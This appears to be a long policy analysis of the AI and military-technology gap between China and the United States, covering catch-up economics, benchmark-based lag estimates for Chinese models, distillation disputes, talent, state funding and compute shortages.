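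This complexity means a copier needs far more absorptive capacity, such as wind tunnels, specialised machine tools and experienced staff. Civilian industry can no longer supply these the way it did in the world wars, when car makers switched to building aircraft. The know-how has also become tacit and spread across thousands of people, so one defector or spy can pass on only a fraction of it.

Gilli and Gilli's main test compares Germany's effort to match a British battleship with China's effort to match an American stealth fighter. Britain commissioned HMS *Dreadnought* in 1906, making all earlier battleships obsolete. Germany had only slightly more than a decade of experience in building modern warships, and its naval chief had obstructed research on turbines, yet it matched the ship within three to five years. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.45 percent of British shells and 2.3 percent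 of German shells hit their targets. China had far more help. Its hackers took about 50 terabytes of data from the Pentagon, including designs of stealth fighters, and Western aerospace companies set up joint ventures in the country. Its J-20 fighter still took about 20 years to develop, roughly as long as the F-22. Gilli and Gilli also cite estimates that a J-20 costs $100–120 million, against $143 million for an F-22. They call this a saving of 14 to 20 percent, although their own figures imply 16 to 30 percent. Either saving is small for a country that was supposed to be able to copy the technology for free.

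Even the original maker can lose tacit knowledge. The United States needed ten years and over $90 million to reproduce a material for its own nuclear warheads, because it had kept few records and most of the experts had left. A follower can also lack the tools to use what it learns. Soviet spies learned how the United States made quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines could not cut metal accurately enough to make them. The Soviet Union could use the stolen information only after it bought better machines in the early 1980s from Japanese and Norwegian companies that broke Western export rules.

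Robert Farley, a specialist in military technology, accepted much of this but questioned how widely it applies in The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019). Many weapons that worry governments, including cruise and ballistic missiles, are much easier to master than stealth. Farley also thought *Dreadnought* was a poor comparison, because it rearranged existing technologies, and Japan and the United States had the idea for an all-big-gun ship first. Precision-guided weapons would be a better modern equivalent, and China seems to have mastered those more fully than stealth. The article he was responding to also omits export controls and patents, which are legal barriers that slow copying, and has little on the legal arms trade, which may spread technology better than hacking does.

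In The Diplomat, Gilli and Gilli replied that *Dreadnought* was the most complex weapon of its day and depended on parts that had only just become available, and that the F-22 also combined improved versions of older technologies. This fairly answers the criticism of the comparison, but doesn't address the omissions. With only two main cases, it is hard to separate the effect of complexity from that of export controls, which Germany did not face to nearly the same degree.

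Other scholars doubted that copying is hard. Gilli and Gilli quote Michael Horowitz as warning that military technology could become "lootable" as it draws more on commercial products, and he had a further exchange with them in *Correspondence* (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues, 2019). The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2019), a Washington think tank, also warned that China might match American military technology, which the Soviet Union never did.

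China's engine troubles, which Gilli and Gilli treated as a glaring weakness, have eased considerably since 2019. This weakens the most pessimistic reading of their evidence, that China was bound to fail, but they never made that claim. They argued that copying a complex weapon no longer saves much time or money, and more than 20 years of work on one fighter is good evidence for that.

### Can a central bureaucracy pioneer?

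In Frey's view, central bureaucracies exploit known technology well but pioneer badly. The main evidence for this is historical. The Soviet Union grew fast enough for the economist Paul Samuelson to predict that it would overtake the United States. It then built Zelenograd, its equivalent of Silicon Valley. Zelenograd had plenty of scientists, but Frey argues that officials controlled all the research there, while inventors in California moved between start-ups that were trying many things at once.

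Capitalist countries met a similar limit. By 1980, Japanese car workers were 17 percent more productive than American ones because manufacturers and suppliers coordinated closely, and about two-thirds of Japanese research went into improving processes. When the computer industry shifted from hardware to software, the same kind of coordination kept newcomers out. Western Europe had finished adopting its backlog of American methods by the 1970s, and its planners could not foresee what to fund next.

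Frey's claim has some counterexamples. The Soviet state launched the first satellite in 1957, Japan's state-owned railway built the first bullet train, and the American government directed both the atomic bomb project and the development of stealth aircraft. In each case, officials could define success in advance and tell whether they had achieved it, which nobody could have done for the personal computer or the internet. Frey's claim therefore seems right about open-ended exploration, but too strong if it means that states cannot pioneer at all.

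Frey uses DeepSeek as support because it was a start-up without strong political connections, although it looks like a counter-example in one respect, since it produced innovative models in a country where the Communist Party has been tightening its control. The solar industry also fits this reading, because much of what people credit to Chinese state planning came from fierce competition between private companies that had state money.

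### What the research rankings measure

People who think China has moved beyond copying often cite the Critical Technology Tracker, from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI). The December 2025 edition ranked China first in 66 of 74 technologies and the United States first in the other eight (ASPI, 2025). In the March 2026 edition, China's total rose to 69 (ASPI, 2026). In 2003–2007, by contrast, the United States led in 60 of the 64 technologies that the tracker then covered, according to Coughter, writing for the American innovation group SSTI.

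The ranking is based on each country's share of the most-cited 10 percent of research papers on each technology over a rolling five years. ASPI says this share measures research intensity as an indicator of a country's future capability, not its current level of technology. ASPI warns of a high risk of monopoly where one country publishes more than three times as much of this research as its nearest competitor and has at least eight of the top ten institutions. China now meets both conditions in 41 technologies.

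There is a reasonable case for counting papers, since about 80 percent of the most cited 0.01 percent later appear in patents, according to la diaria's *El rastreador de tecnologías críticas y el creciente liderazgo de China*. But the newspaper also notes that the tracker does not measure whether anyone has turned the research into products or how widely people use them. Paper counts also miss what companies keep secret, and leading American AI companies now publish little about how they build their best models.

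In 2026, China took the lead on the tracker in three technologies, including natural language processing, the field that produced large language models. Yet the strongest public models still come from American companies. Similarly, China had nearly half of the most cited papers on advanced aircraft engines in the tracker's first edition, in 2023, but its airliner flew on imported engines. Factories do not learn to cast turbine blades by reading or publishing research.

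The tracker is still relevant to the catch-up argument because original research raises f in the catch-up equation and maintains a country's absorptive capacity. The rankings are therefore decent evidence that China is no longer only a copier, though they do little to show that it has caught up.

### Where AI models and AI chips fall

The features that separate quick from slow catch-up give very different results for AI models and for the chips that run them.

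| Feature | AI models | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| What the follower can copy | Published methods, open-weight models and the answers of closed ones | Finished chips, which reveal little about how to make them |
| Tacit knowledge | Moderate, and it moves when researchers change jobs | Very high, and spread across many specialised suppliers |
| Tools | Mainly chips, which a developer can buy, rent or obtain at home | Machines that few companies make, some of which China cannot buy |
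| Movement of the target | Very fast, with new models every few months | Slower, with new generations every year or two |
| Market to learn in | Very large, at home and abroad | Large at home, and American sales limits shield it from competition |

AI models are closer to solar panels than to stealth fighters, and in one respect they are easier to copy than either. Stolen plans for an F-22 leave out most of what its builders know, but a file containing a model's parameters is the finished product, and anyone with enough chips can run it. A thief gains only that generation of model and still has to learn how to train the next one.

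AI advances quickly, but this hinders followers less than it hindered Soviet computer makers, because AI can also be copied quickly. DeepSeek took four months to match OpenAI's o1, whereas the Soviet Union needed about seven years to match a mainframe that IBM was by then replacing. How much a delay matters depends on whether the copy is still useful when it arrives. A model that is several months old can still write software or answer customers, much as a 1945 bomb design still produced a working weapon in 1949. In a direct contest, such as one side's AI attacking computer networks that the other side's AI defends, being slightly behind could matter much more, as it does between a stealth aircraft and a radar.

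In almost every row of the table, chips resemble the technologies where catching up was slow. China has the engineers, the money and the customers, but the precision machines come from suppliers that have spent decades learning to make them, and Western governments block the kind of purchases that got the railway and solar industries started. The home market is the exception, because American limits on chip sales push Chinese buyers towards domestic suppliers, which gives those suppliers the practice that Soviet factories never got.

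## How far behind the United States is China in AI?

Most careful measurements made in 2026 put the best Chinese models between four and eight months behind the best public American ones. Press estimates ranged from a few weeks to nine months. People often measured different things, and some quoted a gap in test scores as if it were a gap in time.

### Turning test scores into months

Evaluators estimate the lag using benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. They find the older American model that performs about as well as a new Chinese one and count the months between the two releases.

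The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, compares American and Chinese models using item response theory, a method developed by exam designers. The method treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question, and estimates every model's ability and every task's difficulty together. If model i has ability θᵢ and task j has difficulty δⱼ, the chance of success is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is an S-shaped curve that equals one half when ability and difficulty match. On CAISI's scale, 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten.

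In April 2026 CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which means GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time on a task that V4 Pro had an even chance of solving. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, so CAISI put it eight months behind.

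DeepSeek's own technical report put the lag at three to six months, according to the newsletter aicentral's *A week of new models*. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* warned that CAISI probably has a political agenda. This is a fair reason to want other evidence, although CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and checked its set-up by reproducing one of DeepSeek's scores. An independent analysis came close to CAISI's figure. Håvard Tveit Ihle, a Norwegian defence researcher, found Chinese models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. He thinks Chinese developers may be tailoring their models to the public tests, possibly without meaning to.

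China did better in CAISI's next evaluation. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) examined a model that the Beijing company Z.ai released in June. Its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its cyber ability was similar to that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. The model was therefore about six months behind overall and four months behind in cyber.

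The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models' cyber skills with 70 short tasks, ranging from novice to expert level, and with attacks on simulated computer networks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports its July 2026 results. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched American models from four months earlier. In the simulated attacks, it got about as far as an American model from nearly seven months earlier. AISI concluded that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for those released between January and September 2025. It cautioned that the results did not show whether open-weight models would also match the large jumps that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

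The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into its Capabilities Index. For each day since 2023, it took the best Chinese model's score and calculated how long ago the best American model last scored at or below that level, treating scores within one point as equal. In data running to December 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. Every model at the frontier in that period was American.

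Epoch's latest general estimate is that open-weight models have lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, up from three months in its October 2025 estimate (Edwards and Emberson, 2026, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*).

Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, scores models from 0 to 100, which doesn't show how far apart they are in time. In April 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 54, according to Open Source For You's *Kimi K2.6 Pushes Open-Weights AI To Within Three Points Of Frontier Models*, and GPT-5.5 reached 60 a few days later. By 27 November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47, according to Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The gaps of six points in April and 18 in November can't be compared to find a trend,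 because Artificial Analysis had changed its method shortly before the November scores. That change is probably also why the newer Kimi model scored lower than the older one.

### How a 3 percent gap can be a six-month lag

The smallest estimates of the gap are percentages. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the gap between the top American and Chinese models had closed "almost completely". The American lead was 2.7 percent in March, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in the state newspaper China Daily. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 3 percent, down from 9 percent in May and 15 percent earlier in the year. The 3 percent figure came from the LiveBench benchmark, on which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's model 83.4, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*.

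These percentages don't measure how long the follower needs to catch up. Suppose the follower is six months behind, so its July model is exactly as good as the leader's January model. Both countries' models take an easy test and a hard one. The numbers below are invented.

| Test | Leader's January model | Leader's July model | Follower's July model | Score gap in July | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
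| Easy | 97 | 100 | 97 | 3 percent | 6 months |
| Hard | 40 | 80 | 40 | 50 percent | 6 months |
| Average of both | 68.5 | 90 | 68.5 | 24 percent | 6 months |

The lag is the same in every row, but the score gap depends on how much room the test leaves for the leader to improve. An index that mixes easy and hard tests can produce almost any percentage between the gaps on those tests.

Real scores follow the same pattern. In CAISI's tests, V4 Pro solved 97 percent of one set of school maths competition problems and GPT-5.5 solved all of them. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model must rewrite a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. The maths test is saturated, meaning the best models score too close to the maximum for it to separate them.

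As benchmarks saturate, a follower seems to catch up even if its lag never changes. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, argues that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, so it is a mistake to use a single set of tests for all models. Some of the fall from 15 percent to 3 percent may therefore be real progress, and some may be due to aging tests. The percentages alone are not enough to separate the two.

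### Kimi K3 and the lead that was "gone"

The release of Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 produced the strongest claims that China had caught up with the United States. On Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' outputs, K3 scored 1,679 for website interfaces, against 1,631 for Claude Fable 5, according to The Decoder. It was the first Chinese model to lead that ranking. A 48-point lead means voters would choose K3's work over Fable 5's about 57 percent of the time. K3 also came third on Artificial Analysis's index, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been released only five weeks and one week earlier.

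Fortune (2026) reported that analysts had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Fable until early 2027. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) declared that "America's commanding lead in advanced AI is gone". Shen's *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* put the gap at "a matter of weeks", and Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, published a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI".

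K3 trailed the best American models by a wide margin on harder tests. It solved about 39 percent of the most difficult problems in FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics questions, while some American models solved close to 90 percent. On 23 July the British and American institutes published a joint cyber test, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In one part, models had to turn known flaws in Chrome's code into working attacks. In 41 attempts, K3 never achieved the most serious result, the ability to run any code on the target, while the strongest models managed it in 20 on average. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached 28.5.

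K3 was still a real advance over GLM-5.2, which had been the strongest open-weight model at cyber tasks a month earlier. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while GLM-5.2 reached only step 11.

How far behind K3 was in general depended on the index. The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calculated the lag on two of them:

- On Artificial Analysis's index, K3 fell between Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, which had come out 49 and 37 days before it. The lag was about a month and a half.
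- On Epoch's index, K3 had a preliminary score of 155.5, between OpenAI models from February and March. The lag was 4.4 to 5.3 months.

More than half of the Artificial Analysis index's weight was on short coding problems and agentic tasks, which suited K3. scaling01 considers the index a better guide to everyday usefulness than to general ability, and this seems right. Epoch's index also accounts for each benchmark's difficulty, but K3's score there was uncertain, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 153.9 to 158.2. That range runs roughly from GPT-5.2's level to GPT-5.5's, so the lag could have been anything from three to seven months. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Kimi K3*, another blogger put the lag at four months or more, with six as the best guess.

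By late November, American companies had released newer models, and Moonshot's K3.1 Pro was 18 points behind the leader on the index where K3 had looked closest. Ahmed's article reported estimates that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. The change of method makes it hard to say how much ground Moonshot lost, but the July claim that the American lead had gone no longer held.

### Why careful estimates still differ

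Even evaluators who measure time rather than scores get different answers, for several reasons.

**The frontier moves in jumps, so the measured lag depends on the starting date.** In Epoch AI's data, the best American models stayed at about 150 points from August to mid-November 2025, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 153. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 reached 150 in April 2026, eight months after the start of that plateau but less than five months after its end. This may explain part of the disagreement between CAISI and Epoch. CAISI matched V4 Pro to GPT-5 and counted from GPT-5's release in August, while Epoch counts from the last day the frontier was still at the follower's level.

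**A new model is closest to the frontier on the day it comes out.** Its country's lag then grows by a day every day until the country releases a better model. CAISI and UK AISI measure the lag at release, so their figures leave out this growth, while Epoch's comparison of the two countries averages the lag over every day. Headlines that follow a launch therefore tend to make the follower look closer than it usually is.

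The UK institute and Epoch's 2026 estimate compare open-weight models with closed ones. This is a good substitute for comparing China with America, because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American models are closed. But it leaves out closed Chinese models, such as Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max.

**The best models may not be public.** Anthropic's staff could use a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it, and even then only selected organisations got access. Estimates of the lag based on public models leave out such systems. Chinese companies also have unreleased models, so the error depends on how much longer American companies hold theirs back. scaling01 guesses that more thorough safety testing in America adds about a month. Nobody outside the companies can check this difference, which is probably the largest unknown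 in these estimates.

The gap varies by skill. K3 led at designing web pages, trailed badly at difficult mathematics and was in between on most other things. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on cyber tasks and six months behind overall. A claim that China is ahead or behind "in AI" therefore needs to specify the skill or use a broad index.

### Is the lag shrinking?

The table leaves out percentage gaps and lists the main estimates of the lag in date order.

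| Period | Ability | Follower | Source | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–2025 | General | Best Chinese model | Epoch AI | 7 on average |
| January–September 2025 | Cyber | Open-weight models | UK AISI | 6–10 |
| October 2025 | General | Open-weight models | Edwards and Emberson | 3 |
| January–May 2026 | General | Open-weight models | Edwards and Emberson | 4 |
| April 2026 | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | 8 |
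| April–June 2026 | Cyber | V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | 4–7 |
| June 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | CAISI | 6 |
| July 2026 | General | Kimi K3 | scaling01, on Epoch's index | 4–5 |
| November 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* | 6–7 |

The lag shrank at first. No Chinese model beat GPT-4 on Epoch's index until May 2024, 14 months after GPT-4's release. Since 2025, the lag in general ability has shown no clear trend. Epoch's estimate of the lag for open-weight models rose slightly, while CAISI's estimate fell from eight months to six between one Chinese model and the next. In cyber, the UK institute found that the lag shrank up to June 2026. Barry's figure for November, from Epoch, suggests that it may have stopped shrinking, although the UK institute and Epoch use different tests.

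In the UK figures, the gap was six to ten months in 2025 and four to seven months in 2026, so the top of the range fell by three months and the bottom by two. An Indian technology executive told NDTV that the gap had fallen from ten months to four and would soon disappear, but this compares the top of the 2025 range with the bottom of the 2026 range. The prediction that the gap will disappear is also unsafe, because the lag in the catch-up equation shrinks quickly at first and then settles above zero.

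The evidence best supports a fairly steady lag of around six months, which narrows when a strong Chinese model comes out and widens again when American companies respond. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, reached a similar view in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* (December 2026). Qian points out that China is "always months behind" on benchmarks of general ability, yet people in Washington keep describing it as about to catch up.

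The gap in ability can grow even if the lag in months stays the same. Epoch AI found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. A seven-month lag equals about three and a half points at the slower pace and about eight at the faster one. The gap in ability matters most in direct contests such as cyber attack and defence.

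The record so far partly supports the catch-up argument. Chinese developers have matched earlier American advances within months, even as the frontier sped up, so the claim that "every lead is temporary" holds for single advances. But in Epoch's data up to December 2025, no Chinese model ever reached the frontier. The catch-up equation predicts a steady lag for a follower that only copies, but the lag would also be steady if Chinese developers' own innovation had sped up along with America's. The lag alone is not enough to tell which of these is happening, and China could take the lead only in the second case.

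## What helps Chinese AI developers catch up, and what holds them back?

Chinese developers keep up partly by copying American companies and learning a great deal from them. They have also invented ways to get more out of each chip, largely because they have far fewer chips than their rivals.

### From o1 to R1

When OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024, it said it had used reinforcement learning to make the model reason at length before answering. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts and training rewards the ones that work. OpenAI also published charts showing that results improved with more of this training and with more time to think, but it did not explain the method and hid most of the model's reasoning from users.

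DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model ten weeks later and the finished R1 in January 2025, with a paper describing how it was trained. DeepSeek started with V3, a general language model it had just completed, and trained it on maths and programming problems whose answers a computer could check. The model attempted each problem many times, and training made the successful kinds of attempt more likely. In an experimental version, DeepSeek gave the model no examples of good reasoning. Its solutions still grew longer during training and began to include checks and corrections, and its score on a difficult American school maths contest rose from about 16 percent to over 70 percent.

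DeepSeek had published this recipe's main algorithm in February 2024, seven months before o1. It learned from OpenAI that the approach was worth a large amount of compute. This is a good example of absorptive capacity, because a company not already working on the problem could have done little with the same hint.

OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had also trained on answers from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek denied using them to teach R1 to reason, but acknowledged that the web pages in V3's training data included many answers from those models. The method used to teach R1 to reason does not seem to depend on such answers. Within a week of R1's release, researchers at Berkeley had reproduced the basic effect in a very small model.

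### Papers, open-weight models and people

In 2017, Google researchers published a paper introducing the transformer, the design behind almost every large language model. Chinese developers built on that paper and on open-weight models such as Meta's Llama. The first model from 01.AI, a start-up that Kai-Fu Lee founded in 2023, used Llama's architecture.

Ideas also travel from China to the United States. Researchers at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing introduced residual connections in 2015. These let each layer of a neural network pass on its input and add a correction to it, which is partly why transformers can have dozens of layers. The Stanford Review's *We Trained China’s AI Researchers*, an opinion piece in a student newspaper, describes a popular Stanford course on reinforcement learning in which students could use only Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models for their final projects.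 It also reports that several researchers said many of the most exciting papers on training models with human feedback now came from China. This evidence is anecdotal, but it suggests that Chinese developers do more than copy.

Being behind saves Chinese AI developers money. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares them to a cyclist who rides behind the leader and faces less wind. These developers can use efficiency gains that American companies have already proved, train on cheaper versions of the same specialised material, read blog posts about promising techniques and pick up ideas that spread from San Francisco house parties.

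Chinese developers gain some knowledge from people who return from the United States, such as Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, and Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu. Some knowledge is also stolen. American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with copying hundreds of confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while working with Chinese start-ups, and a jury convicted him in January 2026. There is much less public evidence of theft than of distillation, though thieves have more reason to hide what they do.

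### What distillation is worth

Training a model on a stronger model's answers avoids much of the trial and error. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* cites a study in which a small DeepSeek model's score on a maths test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent after it trained on 800,000 examples from the company's most powerful model. Developers routinely do this with their own models. American companies at the frontier have no stronger model to copy, and they now spend more than half of their compute on reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024. A follower that can copy the results avoids much of that computation.

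Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the figures behind the company's February accusation against three Chinese companies. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in breach of its terms of service. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. In September, Anthropic said that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages in five months.

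Several Chinese developers dispute the accusation, according to Ahmed. Chinese officials have defended distillation as a standard technique. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports that at a meeting in July they told their American counterparts they were open to acting against distillation where it amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitments. The article also describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and official documents, which show researchers and companies openly using American models' answers to train smaller models. Beijing encourages distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers. Because the practice is well documented, much of the dispute is about scale and permission.

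Anthropic is an interested party, because it competes with these companies and supports export controls, and its figures cover only its own models and the accounts it caught. Even so, the figures are not evidence that DeepSeek owes its success to Claude. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were about 1 percent of the total, and less than a fifth of the number of examples in the study of the small maths model.

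ChinaTalk's article estimates that China is six to seven months behind the US in AI and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow closely. Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, estimates in the Hindustan Times article that the gap could almost double without distillation. Khan attributes the whole difference to distillation, but ChinaTalk attributes it to all the advantages of following, so distillation's own share is uncertain.

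Anthropic has since tightened its defences and said this cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, though the effect may not last. If it does, the lag of the next few Chinese models will be good evidence of how much distillation helped.

At least one Chinese company, TikTok's developer ByteDance, doubts that distillation is a good long-term strategy. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, one reason was to avoid angering the White House. But Chinese media paraphrased Zhang as saying that distillation would at best let ByteDance keep closing the gap, and that it would be "difficult to truly surpass" Claude that way. In the catch-up equation, distillation raises c, the strength of copying, but doesn't directly raise f, the follower's own rate of innovation.

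### Many engineers, few frontier researchers

China produces several times as many science and engineering graduates a year as the United States, but building a frontier model takes at most a few thousand specialists. According to Qian, DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025. The comparison exaggerates the difference in research staff, since Anthropic also employs people to sell and support its products, but it is still evidence against the idea that China keeps up by using more engineers.

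More than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin, judging by papers at NeurIPS, the field's main conference, but many of them work in the United States. Qian reports that researchers of Chinese origin make up 35.7 percent of the top researchers there. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

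Qian concludes that talent flows one way, from China to the United States. The evidence does not quite show that, because the 100 researchers had all moved to America by 2019, which leaves out people who graduated later and never left. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* says that more and more of China's best researchers are staying in China to work. It may be that few of the earlier emigrants return and that fewer people now emigrate.

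American companies still have large advantages in recruiting researchers. Chinese developers pay roughly an eighth as much, and their shortage of compute gives researchers less freedom to try new ideas. A country's supply of chips therefore affects how much talent it can attract.

China's large engineering workforce probably matters more for building data centres, making chips and using AI in factories than for designing frontier models.

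### What the state provides

The best-known Chinese models come from private companies. DeepSeek grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, which paid for its early research. Moonshot is a start-up whose investors include Alibaba. Alibaba, which is listed on the stock market, promised in February 2025 to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on AI and cloud computing over three years.

OpenAI seems to have influenced DeepSeek's choice to build language models more than the Chinese government did. An unnamed source told AI Under Heaven that the company had been considering nuclear fusion, air taxis and chip design, and would probably be working on self-driving cars by now if ChatGPT had not appeared. This is one person's account, but it fits the timing, since the government's AI plan was already five years old when ChatGPT came out.

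Chinese state funding is also smaller than the catch-up argument suggests. Heffernan (2026), in the market commentary *United States vs China*, puts private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. These figures leave out China's guidance funds, state-backed funds that buy stakes in companies the government wants to develop. But the third national chip fund, from 2024, has only about $47.5 billion to spend over several years, and a national AI fund from January 2025 has about $8 billion. Even with a generous allowance for local funds, the Chinese state is not outspending American investors.

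Chinese and American developers start with much the same, mostly Western, internet data, although people often say that China's surveillance system and large population give its developers more. Qian points out that only about 1.1 percent of web content is in Chinese, and that Chinese platforms such as WeChat block outsiders from collecting their text and rarely share data with each other. Progress increasingly depends on the later stages of training, which need specialised tasks and examples, and China's industry for producing those is much less developed.

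The government does help in other ways. According to ServerNews' *Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году* (2026), officials plan to quadruple the country's AI computing capacity by 2030, a modest target next to the 177 percent growth they reported for the year to June 2026. Local governments have reportedly halved electricity bills for some data centres that use Chinese chips. Huang Ping, in an essay that Sinification translated, thinks heavy spending on basic research is a poor use of China's strengths. He would rather the state bought AI products, because he thinks orders from government departments and state-owned companies would give developers more reason to improve them.

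State direction can also slow a company down. In 2025, DeepSeek reportedly delayed a new model after failing to train it on Huawei chips, which officials had encouraged it to use.

### The shortage of compute

Analysts usually measure compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same amount of work. In the table, the figures for chips and the two sites come from Epoch AI, the data-centre capacity figures from *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), and the spending figures from Heffernan. Nvidia sells its chips worldwide, so not all of its output counts as American compute.

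| Measure, 2026 | China | United States | American advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculations per second, leading chip | 2 quadrillion (Huawei Ascend 950) | 13.5 quadrillion (Nvidia B300) | 7 times |
| Chips made by the leading company | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | 4 times |
| Compute of those chips, in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million | 26 times |
| A leading AI data centre, in H100-equivalents | 81,000 (Horinger) | About 1.1 million (Colossus 2) | 14 times |
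| Power capacity of all data centres | Over 24 gigawatts | 56 gigawatts | 2 times |
| Spending by the largest technology companies | $102 billion | $764 billion | 7 times |

Huawei makes a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and each is far weaker, so the total computing power it produces is far less than a quarter of Nvidia's. Its main shortage is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Much of Huawei's output so far has relied on foreign parts. A teardown of its best chip of 2025 found processor dies made by the Taiwanese company TSMC and memory from South Korea. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile in 2026. With only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's until 2028.

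Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images to estimate the capacity of Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units to estimate how much heat the buildings could shed, and therefore how much power the chips could draw. They then used Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips it had probably installed. They estimated the site's capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7 percent of that of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. The error range is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000, but even the upper figure is only about 12 percent of Colossus 2's capacity. Two other Chinese sites probably match or slightly exceed Horinger.

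China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but this cannot make up for its shortage of chips. According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, Nvidia's newest chips do about 2.5 times as much work per unit of power as Chinese chips, so a Chinese data centre with the same power supply would have only 40 percent of the compute of an American one. Cheap power makes that inefficiency bearable. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the Horinger site's power use at 170 megawatts. At the same power use per chip, all the chips Huawei will make in 2026 would need less than 2 gigawatts, a small part of the capacity China already has, so more electricity would add little until China has more chips.

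Chinese companies make up some of the difference by renting American-designed chips in other countries, mainly in the Malaysian state of Johor. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips provide about a fifth of China's compute and a third of what it can use to train frontier models. That third equals about 1.2 million H100s, roughly what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. According to ServerNews, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expects China's total compute, including rented chips, to grow from 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 8.8 million in 2027, with American-designed chips providing about 65 percent of it.

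In November 2026, the US Commerce Department's export control bureau (BIS, 2026) issued a rule meant to stop companies from getting round limits on chip shipments by renting the chips remotely. Exporters need a licence to supply a foreign data centre that gives a Chinese-owned company access to more than about 760 H100s' worth of compute, well under half of the 2,048 chips that DeepSeek used to train V3. The rule can also cover chips that a data centre has already installed, if it starts using them for Chinese customers (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

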